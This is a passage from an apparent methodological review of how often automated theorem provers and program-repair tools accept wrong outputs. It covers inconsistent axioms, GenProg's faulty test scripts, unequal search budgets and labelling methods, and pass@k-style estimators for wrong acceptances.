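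The lean-eval benchmark handles the two risks separately. According to Lean, people review each new problem before it is added, and an automatic tool called comparator verifies the solutions.

### Contradictory axioms and longer searches

Older automated provers, such as E and Vampire, are enumerative tools that don't use language models. They derive consequences from a set of axioms by fixed rules, in an order set by heuristics. To prove a statement, they usually assume it is false and look for a contradiction. If the axioms already contradict each other, the prover can find a contradiction that has nothing to do with the statement, and it will still report a proof.

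In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues searched for such contradictions in SUMO, a collection of axioms about everyday concepts. The version they used had 55,588 axioms and related statements. SUMO's developers had believed it was consistent until a competition between provers exposed a contradiction.

The researchers extracted 48,600 overlapping subsets of the axioms and ran E on each for three seconds. E found contradictions in 653 of them, all involving the same axiom, which defined the union of two classes using the wrong relation. After removing that axiom, the researchers found no more contradictions, but E had run out of time on 85% of the subsets, so others may remain. The same method found two contradictions in OpenCyc, another collection of everyday knowledge, and none in Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics.

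To test the method, researchers planted errors in Mizar by removing the assumption that something is non-empty or non-zero from more than 6,000 statements. They ran E for 30 seconds on each of 3,600 subsets, repaired the faulty statements behind any contradictions, and repeated the process.

In the first round, E took an average of 10 seconds to find a contradiction. By the fifth round it took 23 seconds, and after the seventh it stopped finding any, although almost every subset still contained a faulty statement. The researchers kept running the process, and E found one more contradiction in the eleventh round, after 29.5 seconds, just within the time limit. In total, the process found 53 faulty statements.

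Schulz and colleagues conclude that more time would very likely reveal more contradictions. The rising search times support this, although the researchers didn't run E with a longer limit. The choice of prover also matters. With the same 30-second limit, Vampire found contradictions in 297 of the subsets where E could no longer find any, and repeated rounds with Vampire exposed another 29 faulty statements.

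In Benzmüller's study, a longer time limit didn't lead to any unwanted proofs. Between them, the provers proved 227 of 294 theorems within 10 seconds and 232 within 60, but under both limits they proved none of the 45 statements that the original study had refuted or left open.

Extra time helps some tools much more than others. In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024), raising the time limit from 60 to 600 seconds let the solver cvc5 prove almost 50% more problems, but the prover E only 11% more. So if E finds no new contradictions when given ten times as long, that is weak evidence that the axioms are consistent.

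As a simple safeguard, Schulz and colleagues suggest checking that a proof uses the statement it is supposed to prove. If the proof uses only the axioms, the prover has found a contradiction among them.

### When a longer limit lowers the wrong share

Axioms can also be wrong without contradicting each other. Álvez, Lucio and Rigau (2015), in *Evaluating the Competency of a First-Order Ontology*, tested a version of SUMO with 3,556 statements that should follow from it and their negations, which should not. They ran Vampire on all 7,112 with four time limits. A proof of a negation indicates a mistake in the axioms or in the test, so it counts as a wrong acceptance here.

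| Time limit | Wanted proofs | Unwanted proofs | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 478 | 482 | 50% |
| 120 seconds | 482 | 482 | 50% |
| 300 seconds | 484 | 484 | 50% |
| 600 seconds | 894 | 487 | 35% |

The paper's total for 600 seconds implies 794 wanted proofs instead of 894, which would make the wrong share 38%. By either count, the last increase in the time limit added hundreds of wanted proofs and only three unwanted ones, about 1% of the proofs added.

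The unwanted proofs were easy to find. They used about three axioms on average, while the wanted proofs at 600 seconds used more than 14. Weakened statements in Lean show the same pattern. The mistakes produce short proofs, which the prover finds early, and extra time mostly goes towards harder statements that do follow.

The jump in wanted proofs between 300 and 600 seconds is surprisingly large, since earlier increases in the time limit added almost none. The longer limit may have led Vampire to use different search strategies, in which case the result doesn't show the effect of time alone.

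## Why rates from older and newer tools do not form one curve

For more than ten years, researchers have measured how often repair tools return wrong patches. The table lists results for five tools by date, but these results do not form one curve. GenProg's figures come from a 2015 re-audit of its patches, described below, and the others come from studies in the previous sections.

| Tool | Bugs with an accepted patch | Of these, wrong | Wrong share |
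|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg (2012) | 18 | at least 16 | at least 89% |
| Prophet, default search space (2016) | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 200 samples per bug (2025) | 133 | at least 39 | at least 29% |
| Passerine, Google's agent (2025) | 93 | at least 36 | at least 39% |
| Agentless with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 229 | 50 | 22% |

Depending on which rows are compared, the rates could suggest that stronger search leads to fewer wrong answers or to more. The wrong share falls from 89% in the first row to 22% in the last, and newer tools use large language models and far more computing power. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found language-model tools less prone to overfitting than other repair tools. But the wrong share rises from 32% for Prophet to at least 39% for Passerine,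 which could suggest the opposite effect by the same reasoning.

Both conclusions rest on a dose-response comparison, with search strength as the dose and the wrong share as the response. This comparison is valid only if newer tools rank higher on a common scale of search strength, the wrong shares measure the same thing, and nothing else that affects those shares changed along with search strength. The tools in the table meet none of these conditions.

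### Budgets in different units

The next table gives the limits that researchers set for eight tools. GenProg's limits come from its 2012 evaluation, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues). The last three tools write proofs in Lean, and their limits come from *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

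| Tool | Limit for one task | Rule for stopping or scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 10 parallel trials, each with up to 10 generations from a population of 40 patches, or 12 hours | stops when any trial finds a patch that passes |
| Prophet | 12 hours | keeps going after the first plausible patch |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 200 patches | repaired if any plausible patch is correct |
| Passerine | 20 attempts of up to 25 steps | repaired if any plausible patch is correct |
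| E, searching for contradictions in Mizar | 30 seconds | stops at the first contradiction |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction | 184 attempts, each a proof and two revisions | solved if any attempt passes |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 2,048 attempts | solved if any attempt passes |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, one run | 30 minutes, 128 rounds of splitting the goal into at most 32 lemmas, 128 rounds of proof writing per lemma | stops when it has proved every lemma |

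The newer repair tools try fewer candidates than the older ones. Prophet tried tens of thousands of patch templates for some bugs, while DeepSeek-Coder wrote 200 patches and Passerine made 20 attempts. But the newer tools may well use more computation, since each of Passerine's attempts took 16 to 20 calls to a large model.

These units can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, even for a single tool. In the same 12 hours, Prophet tested more than three times as many templates for one bug as for another. The amount of testing per candidate also varies. GenProg ran each candidate on the failing tests and a random tenth of the passing ones, then ran the full suite only on candidates with the best possible score on that sample.

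Leang and colleagues give enough detail to compare two provers in three units. Their own prover, Pythagoras-Prover, starts from scratch on every attempt. Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction revises its failed proofs, so it has to process the earlier proof each time it writes a new one. A language model relates every new token to all the tokens before it, which makes writing after a long text more expensive. Leang and colleagues estimate this attention work as

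ma + a(a + 1)/2

where m is the number of tokens the model starts from and a is the number it writes. The table applies their average token counts to one problem from PutnamBench.

| | Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction | Pythagoras-Prover | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 184 | 1,024 | 5.6 |
| Tokens written | 11.7 million | 19.2 million | 1.6 |
| Attention work | 195 billion | 185 billion | 0.95 |
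| Problems solved in the whole benchmark | 86 | 88 | |

Pythagoras-Prover made more than five times as many attempts as its rival but did slightly less attention work. Even attention work is only a rough guide to the resources used, because it ignores model size and hardware speed.

Goedel-Code-Prover, which proves that programs meet their specifications, is even harder to place on a scale of attempts. It proved 68.8% of the tasks in the Verina benchmark with 32 runs per task, and Li and colleagues compare it with provers that had 128 attempts. If each run counts as one attempt, it had a quarter of their budget. But one run allows up to 128 rounds of splitting and 32 × 128 rounds of proof writing, or 4,224 calls to the model, so 32 runs allow about 135,000. The 30-minute limit probably ends most runs long before they reach the maximum number of calls. Li and colleagues say that the comparison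 doesn't match the amount of computation used.

### One generator at two budgets

A difference in budget alone can produce gaps as large as those in the opening table. In the earlier invented example of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the generator gives wrong answers 43% of the time with 1,000 candidates per task and 12% of the time with 10. If one paper reported the 43% for an older tool and another reported the 12% for a newer one, a reader would probably credit the newer tool with removing most of the errors, even though both tools use the same generator.

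Different budgets can also hide a real difference between tools. Suppose the newer tool is worse, because the chance that a candidate is wrong but accepted is 0.02 instead of 0.01, and everything else is equal. Under the first-accept rule, the wrong shares are:

| | 10 candidates per task | 1,000 candidates per task |
|---|---|---|
| Older tool | 12% | 43% |
| Newer tool | 21% | 49% |

The newer tool does worse at both budgets. But if the older tool's published error rate is for 1,000 candidates and the newer tool's is for 10, the newer tool appears to do better, with a rate of 21% compared with 43%.

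In this example, the comparison favours the tool with the smaller budget. It favours the tool with the larger budget when wrong answers come early, as with trivial misformalised statements, because a larger budget then lowers the share of answers that are wrong. Readers can't tell which tool an unequal budget favours unless they know how the errors are distributed over the tasks.

### One patch or any of many

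Studies also differ in which patches they judge. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), an early evaluation of repair tools on Defects4J, stopped each tool at its first patch, which one author then checked by hand. The paper notes that a tool might have generated a correct patch later if it had kept running. For DeepSeek-Coder and Passerine, researchers looked at every plausible patch and counted a bug as repaired if any was correct.

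The second rule can only lower the wrong share for a given set of patches. In its default search space, SPR returned a wrong first patch for 48% of bugs (10 of 21). If a bug counts as repaired when any of the first ten plausible patches is correct, the wrong share falls to 33% (7 of 21). Counting patches instead of bugs changes the share much more. Only 25 of the 2,849 plausible patches from Prophet's default runs were correct, so 99% were wrong, compared with 32% in the opening table.

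The choice of rule can even change whether the wrong share rises or falls with budget. Here is the invented generator again, scored in both ways:

| Candidates per task | Wrong share if the first accepted candidate counts | Wrong share if any correct accepted candidate is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 9% |
| 100 | 36% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 7% |

With 1,000 candidates, the tool eventually finds a correct answer to most of the hard tasks, but a wrong one usually comes first. A paper using the stricter rule would report that a hundredfold increase in budget more than tripled the wrong share, while one using the lenient rule would report a small improvement. Both would be accurate, but the lenient figure assumes that somebody can pick the correct candidate out of the pool.

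Prophet's 32% is the share for first patches, and DeepSeek-Coder's 29% uses the lenient rule. The three-point difference is therefore biased in favour of DeepSeek-Coder, the newer tool.

### GenProg's record

GenProg's row in the opening table would look very different if it came from the tool's original evaluation. Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs for an average of $7.32 each. They compared two of the patches with the human fixes in detail, but left a broader study of patch quality for later.

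In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked the 414 patches that GenProg's developers had published. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, reran the tests and compared the output with the correct output. They found that 110 patches passed and the other 304 failed tests that GenProg had supposedly used to accept them.

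The faults were in the scripts that ran the tests. In php, the test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of the PHP interpreter and checked only part of the script's exit code. If a patch made the interpreter crash, that part could be zero, which GenProg counted as a pass. Of 196 patches for php, 29 actually passed. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited normally, not the image it produced. They accepted 137 patches that gave wrong output.

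Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 were equivalent to deleting some code or making a function return early. One libtiff bug, for example, involved a faulty check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run their own code. Qi and colleagues found five correct patches, three for one bug and two for another. The wrong share depends on whether one counts patches or bugs, and on which scripts decide what passes:

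| Unit and scripts | Accepted | With a correct patch | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, original scripts | 414 | 5 | 99% |
| Bugs, original scripts | 55 | 2 | 96% |
| Patches, corrected scripts | 110 | 5 | 95% |
| Bugs, corrected scripts | 18 | 2 | 89% |

The wrong yield changes more, falling from 50% of the 105 bugs to 15%. The cost per repair also looks different when only correct repairs count. The whole experiment cost $403 and produced at most two, so each cost at least $200.

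The script faults made GenProg's share of wrong patches look higher than its search alone would have produced, which exaggerates any improvement since. Two other early tools, RSRepair and AE, had similar problems with the same scripts. Newer benchmarks have such faults too. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called UTBoost, which repaired the programs that read test logs for SWE-bench. The repairs alone changed the recorded results of 64 patches on SWE-bench Lite and 79 on SWE-bench Verified. A faulty script can also reject a patch that passes, so the direction of the bias is unknown until someone checks.

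Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs where it had produced one. It found 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added tests against those, GenProg found no patches. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's space. GenProg could therefore have produced very few correct repairs, however large its search budget.

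Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a repair tool that only removes functionality. For the bugs it could patch, its search spaces held between 737 and 1,699 candidates. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, so 89% were wrong, the same share as for GenProg and AE. If that share mainly reflected search strength, a tool that tries little more than deletions would not be expected to match two more elaborate ones. All three tools were run on the same bugs and tests, and almost all the patches they found removed functionality.

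### Different tasks

The bugs used to test repair tools have changed since 2012. According to Long and Rinard, 36 of GenProg's 105 bugs were intentional changes to what the program does, so there was nothing to repair. GenProg produced a correct patch for only one of the other 69. Newer tools are mostly tested on Java bugs from Defects4J, Python issues from SWE-bench, or a company's internal bugs, with different test suites.

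Older and newer tools also get different information. GenProg received only the program and its tests, while an agent working on SWE-bench gets an English description of the problem. The description should make correct patches more likely, but it can be incomplete. An inspection of SWE-bench Lite that Wu and colleagues cite found that 10% of the issues lacked information needed to solve them, such as the exact name or text the tests expect. On those tasks, a patch has almost no chance of passing the hidden tests, and any patch that passes a weaker test will probably count as wrong.

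The tools also get different amounts of help finding the faulty code. Qi and colleagues note that a developer had to tell GenProg which file to edit. In many language-model experiments, the prompt contains the faulty function. Campos and colleagues tested 13 models on bugs in four programming languages and found that repair succeeded much less often when an automatic tool had to locate the fault. Giving the location probably lowers the wrong share, because it makes correct patches easier to find. But it could also raise it, because it concentrates the search on code where wrong patches can pass the failing test.

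For provers, even the cause of the wrong acceptances has changed. Vampire's unwanted proofs from the SUMO axioms came from mistakes in the axioms or the tests, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's wrong proofs on PutnamBench came from a bug in Lean. The shares of wrong acceptances overlap (35% to 50% for Vampire, 31% to 44% for DeepSeek), but they measure different problems, so a fix for one prover, such as correcting the axioms or updating Lean, would not help the other.

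The checks also differ between recent Lean provers. Leang and colleagues accept a proof if it compiles without placeholders and contains the original statement word for word. They used Lean 4.9, which still had the bug that could hide a gap. Li and colleagues also reject any proof that depends on more than the three standard axioms, so a proof with a hidden gap would fail their check but might pass the one Leang and colleagues used. A difference in wrongly accepted proofs between these provers could therefore come entirely from the checks.

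### Different labels

Early repair papers rarely assessed whether a patch was correct. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), they usually reported the number of patches that passed all the tests, until work by Smith and colleagues drew attention to the difference. Their published results therefore don't include the share of passing patches that were incorrect, and any such figure for these tools depends on a later audit.

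*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) reports that later studies rely either on hand labels, often by the developers of one of the tools, or on automatically generated tests. These methods can give very different results for the same patches. Wu and colleagues describe a collection of 638 patches for Defects4J, of which people had labelled 381 (60%) as overfitting. A set of generated tests called RGT flagged 290 (45%). Another tool, DiffTGen, caught 143 of the 381 overfitting patches, which would be only 22% of the collection, not counting any correct patches it flagged by mistake.

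Generated tests miss faults, so they tend to lower the measured share of wrong patches. Hand labels can also be too lenient. RGT flagged 16 of the 257 patches that people had labeled correct, and a closer look confirmed that ten were mislabeled. The other six were false alarms.

Some patches are hard to label as correct or incorrect. The PatchDiff audit found 260 accepted patches that behaved differently from the developer's fix on some input. People inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The share of incorrect patches in this sample is 29% if the uncertain ones count as correct, 85% if they are excluded, and 95% if they count as incorrect. None of these figures applies to accepted patches in general, because all 77 came from the group that behaved differently from the developer's fix.

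Wu and colleagues report these cases in a November 2026 audit of 33 studies, from the early repair tools to coding agents. For each study they recorded where the tests came from and whether the tool could see them, which behaviour they covered, what determined the expected results, whether the tests ran properly, and how the researchers decided on the final labels. They decline to combine the studies into one rate of incorrect patches or to read a trend over time from them. They checked each other's coding but didn't code independently, so another team might classify some studies differently. The argument against combining the rates doesn't depend on those classifications, since the counts alone show that the denominators differ.

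Their audit also includes a checker whose error rate changed although it stayed nominally the same. In its original evaluation, the filter PATCH-SIM let through 44% of the patches labelled incorrect and rejected none of the 29 labelled correct. In a later study with different patches, it let through 283 of 493 (57%) and rejected 3 of 10. A checker's chance of accepting a wrong patch depends on what the wrong patches look like, and a new generation of tools produces different ones. A fair comparison requires running old and new tools against the same checker, but that doesn't give their wrong candidates the same chance of being accepted.

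### Search during training

GenProg has no prior training, while a language model's training data may include the developers' fixes for the bugs it is tested on. Fixes for public benchmarks are on the internet, and Defects4J has been in use since at least 2015. A model that has memorised a fix can produce a correct patch in its first few attempts, which lowers its share of wrong patches without any improvement in the search or the tests. Memorisation therefore makes newer tools look better than they would on new bugs, and it can't have helped GenProg.

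Wu and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting, because a task's tests can be weak or strong whether or not the model has seen its answer. It is also hard to measure. Leang and colleagues rewrote the problems in miniF2F, a set of school competition problems in Lean, and tested five provers on the new versions. All five did worse. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, for instance, fell from 88.1% to 83.6%. The provers may have partly memorised the originals, or some of the rewritten problems may be harder.

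Sampling budgets also leave out the search done during training, which can be extensive. To train Goedel-Code-Prover, Li and colleagues first had other models try to split and prove goals, and kept 151,000 examples whose final proof Lean accepted. They then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with 64 problems per step and 8 outputs per problem, or 51,200 outputs in all. The score that rewarded the model for splitting goals well during training also ranks its attempts when it is in use.

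One can't simply add this search to the budget per task, because its share per task depends on how many tasks people use the prover for. The 51,200 outputs come to 120 per task over the 427 tasks in the paper's evaluation, but to almost nothing per task over a million. The reinforcement learning partly replaced sampling. With 20 runs per task, it raised the score on Verina from 53.9% to 57.1%. Without it, the model reached 66.1% with 32 runs, so the training was worth roughly three extra runs per task. However, Li and colleagues trained the model only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

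Training against a faulty checker can also raise the wrong share, as it did for LongCat-Flash-Prover. With the same sampling budget, the version trained with the faulty scripts had a wrong share of 71%, and the version trained with the stricter check had a wrong share of 29%. A plot of wrong share against number of samples would not show that this difference came from the checker used in training.

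### What a large gap can still show

Some comparisons remain useful despite these objections, because a gap can be too large for any plausible correction to remove. GenProg's 89% and DeepSeek-Coder's 29% both come from the lenient rule, and researchers checked both tools' patches against the developers' fixes. The most serious remaining bias is probably memorisation. For DeepSeek-Coder's share to reach 89% on unfamiliar bugs, 79 of its 94 correct repairs would have to become wrong. GenProg's share is based on only 18 bugs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 97%, but even reaching the low end would require about 50 of the 94 repairs to become wrong.

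That much memorisation seems unlikely, so DeepSeek-Coder probably does return a smaller share of wrong patches than GenProg did. But this doesn't support the claim that stronger search made the difference, because DeepSeek-Coder tried 200 patches per bug, while GenProg could try 4,000 or more if all its trials ran to the limit. A simpler explanation is that the language model can write correct patches that GenProg's search space doesn't contain.

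The smaller gaps in the opening table are less reliable. Prophet and Passerine differ by 7 percentage points. Changing the selection rule moved SPR's share by 15 points, and changing the labelling method moved the share in the collection of 638 patches by up to 38. Either change could reverse the order of Prophet and Passerine.

A team choosing between two repair tools may not care why their rates differ. It wants to know how each tool performs with its normal settings, including its budget and selection rule, so it can reasonably compare them at different budgets. The comparison still has to use the same tasks and labelling method, and the bugs should be new to both tools.

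The first international competition on program repair, held in 2024, met most of these conditions. Campos and colleagues report that the organisers ran all the tools in one environment, with strict resource limits and previously unseen bugs. The best tool in one Java category correctly fixed 5 of 50 bugs, and many tools fixed none. Campos and colleagues also cite an experiment with five repair tools and 60 C programs in which the results changed with the configuration. A team that chooses a tool based on its results at normal settings and then raises the limit from 10 candidates to 1,000 can no longer rely on the published rate.

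## Using pass@k for correct and for wrong outputs

Most papers on tools that sample candidates report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k candidates succeeds. If the accepted candidates are labeled as correct or wrong, the same formula gives the probability that the tool accepts at least one wrong candidate for each budget k.

### Estimating pass@k from a larger sample

If each candidate for a task succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing k candidates and checking whether any succeeds gives only a yes or no for each task, and the results vary a lot from batch to batch.

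Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that is now standard, along with the HumanEval tasks. They draw a larger pool of n candidates, count the c successes, and work out how often k candidates picked at random from the pool would include at least one success. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k candidates from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

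1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. Any k positions in the pool, chosen before looking at the results, hold independent draws, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula averages over every choice of k positions, which doesn't change the expected value.

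Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 75%. A pool of two samples has no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The substitution gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

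The shortcut underestimates pass@k because 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p, so an overestimate of p raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Chen and colleagues describe the shortcut as drawing k candidates with replacement from the pool of n, so the same failure can come up twice. They found that some underestimation remains even when n is more than five times k.

The bias depends on n, so identical tools can get different scores if their sample counts differ. With p = 0.05, the true pass@10 is 40%. The shortcut gives 34% on average with 20 samples and 39% with 200. Pool sizes differ this much in practice. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the evaluation of the model StarCoder used 200 samples per task for open models and 20 for models available only through an API. The correct estimator removes the bias, but a smaller pool still gives a noisier result.

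*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that another shortcut, putting the average success rate of tasks of unequal difficulty into the formula, has the opposite bias and can overstate pass@k. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the average chance of a correct candidate is 15.1%, which would imply a pass@10 of 81%. The true figure is 50%, because ten attempts rarely solve a hard task. Researchers should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

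The n samples also have to be separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes code that used the number of unit tests as n and the number of tests passed as c. A single program that passed 4 of its 10 tests would get a pass@5 of 97.6%, even though it is the only attempt and it failed.

### What counts as a success

The formula works for any definition of success. If success means passing the visible tests, c is the number of plausible candidates, and pass@k is the probability of finding a plausible one. It can then rise with k even if the tool never writes a correct candidate.

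Campos and colleagues define c as the number of plausible patches. They generated about 195,000 patches, too many to review by hand, and cite earlier research in which plausibility correlated strongly with correctness. With 15 patches per bug, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass@1 on a set of 100 Java bugs was 45%, and its pass@5 was 59%. Both figures are based on plausible patches, so the 14-point gain doesn't show how many more bugs had a correct one.

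Another experiment by Campos and colleagues shows how a wrong patch can raise the pass@k score. An automatic tool chose three functions for each prompt, and for 72 of 100 bugs none of the three was the faulty one. Two models still produced plausible patches for one of these 72 bugs, which they attribute to overfitting. Both results count as successes in pass@k.

A stricter second check solves this problem if it is accurate. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) defines secure-pass@k, which counts a program as a success only if it passes both the unit tests and a security check.

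### Two measures of wrong acceptances

Suppose that, of the n candidates for a task, the checker accepts c correct ones and w wrong ones. With c as the number of successes, the estimator gives the chance that k candidates include a correct one. Replacing c with w gives the chance that they include a wrong acceptance, which can be called any-wrong@k:

1 − C(n − w, k) / C(n, k)

Security research already uses a similar measure. *SALLM* (2023) defines vulnerable@k as the probability that at least one of k generated programs is vulnerable, and *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports such a rate alongside pass@k. These rates cover all generated programs, whereas any-wrong@k counts only wrong candidates that the checker accepts.

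*CIPHER* (2026), a study of cryptographic code, explains that success and harm need different measures because one correct sample is enough for a developer who can pick it out, while an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw.

Any-wrong@k is useful when people keep the whole pool, for example as training data. It overstates the risk from a tool that returns only the first accepted candidate, because a correct candidate may come first. That tool needs a different measure, first-accepted-wrong@k:

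w / (c + w) × [1 − C(n − c − w, k) / C(n, k)]

The formula comes from shuffling the n candidates and letting the tool try the first k. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of those k passes the checker. As in the count for an enumerated space, the random order makes the first accepted candidate wrong with probability w/(c + w). This probability is the same wherever that candidate falls in the order, so the two probabilities multiply. Replacing w with c in the numerator gives the chance that the first accepted candidate is correct. If the checker accepts no candidates, both chances are zero.

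Stroebl and colleagues estimated the same outcomes by shuffling their samples 1,000 times. The formula gives the exact average over all possible orders.

Here are the results for a task with 200 samples, of which 4 are correct and 6 are wrong acceptances:

| Candidates tried (k) | Correct candidate present | Wrong acceptance present | First accepted is correct | First accepted is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
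| 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 18.7% | 26.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 68.7% | 82.7% | 37.9% | 56.9% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 40.0% | 60.0% |

At k = 10, the tool returns a candidate 40.9% of the time, and 60% of those candidates are wrong. About 4.6% of draws contain both a correct candidate and a wrong one that is accepted, so the columns for the first accepted candidate are lower than those for presence. At k = 200, pass@k counts the task as fully solved, but a tool that returns the first accepted candidate would give a wrong answer 60% of the time.

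The counts should include duplicates. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* criticises an earlier security score for leaving them out. If nine of ten programs are copies of the same vulnerable one and the tenth is secure, that score is 50%, although a program drawn at random has only a 10% chance of being secure.

Some checkers make random errors, so a single pass among hundreds of samples may mean little. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, therefore also uses a version of pass@k that requires at least two successes. The stricter version is less useful for a test suite, which accepts the same wrong patch every time. In the example above, requiring two successes at k = 10 would lower the figure for wrong acceptances from 26.8% to 3.0%, but it would also lower the figure for correct candidates from 18.7% to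 1.3%.

### From one task to a whole benchmark

The wrong yield at budget k is the average of first-accepted-wrong@k over all tasks. The wrong share is the wrong yield divided by the average chance that the tool returns anything.

Averaging the wrong shares of individual tasks gives a different and misleading result. Suppose the tool runs on the task above and an easier one with 58 correct and 2 wrong acceptances among 200 samples. With one candidate per task, it returns an expected total of 0.35 answers, of which 0.04 are wrong, or 11%. With ten candidates per task, it returns 1.38 answers, of which 0.28 are wrong, or 20%. The marginal wrong share, measured among the answers added by the larger budget, is 23%. The wrong shares of the two tasks are 60% and 3% at every budget, so their average stays at 32% and does not show the increase.

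The formula also reduces the labelling needed. The checker already gives c + w, the number of accepted candidates for each task, so only the fraction w/(c + w) depends on human judgment. Labelling one randomly chosen accepted candidate per task gives an unbiased estimate of that fraction, and the same label works for every k. The estimate for a single task is crude, but errors tend to average out over hundreds of tasks. This doesn't work for any-wrong@k or for pass@k on correct outputs, because they aren't proportional to w or c.

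### AlphaCode's limit on submissions

In a programming contest, a system can generate any number of programs privately, but each wrong submission incurs a penalty. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measures its contest system with n@k, the percentage of problems solved with n submissions chosen from k samples. Here n is the number of submissions, not the pool size.

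For each problem, AlphaCode writes up to a million programs and discards the roughly 99% that fail the example tests in the problem statement. It then runs the rest on generated inputs, groups programs that give the same outputs, and submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to ten. A submission is correct if it passes the hidden tests.

Ordinary pass@k is the same as k@k, where the system may submit all k samples. If the system instead submits one program picked at random from those that pass the example tests, 1@k is the chance that a first-accept tool returns a correct answer. In the example with 4 correct and 6 wrong acceptances, 1@10 is 16.3% and 10@10 is 18.7%.

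The difference is much greater in large pools. Suppose 10,000 of a million programs pass the example tests and 100 of those are correct. The pool contains a correct program, but ten submissions chosen at random from the programs that pass include one only 9.6% of the time. Better selection narrows this gap. On AlphaCode's validation problems, grouping raised the largest model's 10@k from 16.9% to 21.0% with 1,000 samples, and from 31.8% to 34.2% with a million.

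A problem solved on the tenth submission counts the same as one solved on the first, so n@k limits wrong submissions without measuring them. In ten simulated contests with a limit of ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% of participants on average and made 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit, it ranked in the top 48.8% but made 28.8 submissions per solved problem. A team reviewing patches might not accept that many failures, even though contest rules allow them.

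Li and colleagues also checked how often programs that pass all of a benchmark's tests are wrong. For each dataset, they randomly selected 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and examined one passing program per problem by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
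| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The team created the added tests by altering existing inputs, and kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions produced the same output. They also dropped problems whose tests were still too weak, so the fall from 62% to 4% isn't due to the new tests alone. With 50 programs per dataset, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 18% to 45% for HumanEval and 0.5% to 14% for the improved CodeContests.

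The rows also differ in sample count. Li and colleagues note that fewer samples tend to lower the share of wrong programs, so HumanEval's 30% might have been higher with a million samples per problem. The audit shows that a score based on a benchmark's own tests can be far too high, but it doesn't rank the datasets at equal k.

### Values of k larger than the pool

The estimator is undefined when k is greater than n, because a pool of 200 candidates is too small to draw 1,000 from. Predicting results for larger budgets requires a model of how success rates vary between tasks.

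In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to each task's numbers of successes and attempts. The curve's shape near zero matters most, because at large k the only tasks still unsolved are those where attempts almost never succeed. They therefore allocate more of the sampling budget to the hardest tasks. They found this more accurate than the common method of extending a straight line through the early results on a logarithmic plot, which can be wrong because the early trend may not continue.

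Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested a similar method with five attempts per task and a target of k = 60. They measured two metrics related to pass@k: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. The average error was between 1 and 7 percentage points, depending on the dataset, compared with 13 to 15 points when they used the observed success rates directly. On a set of only 30 problems, though, the 95% confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the standard estimator whenever the pool has at least k samples.

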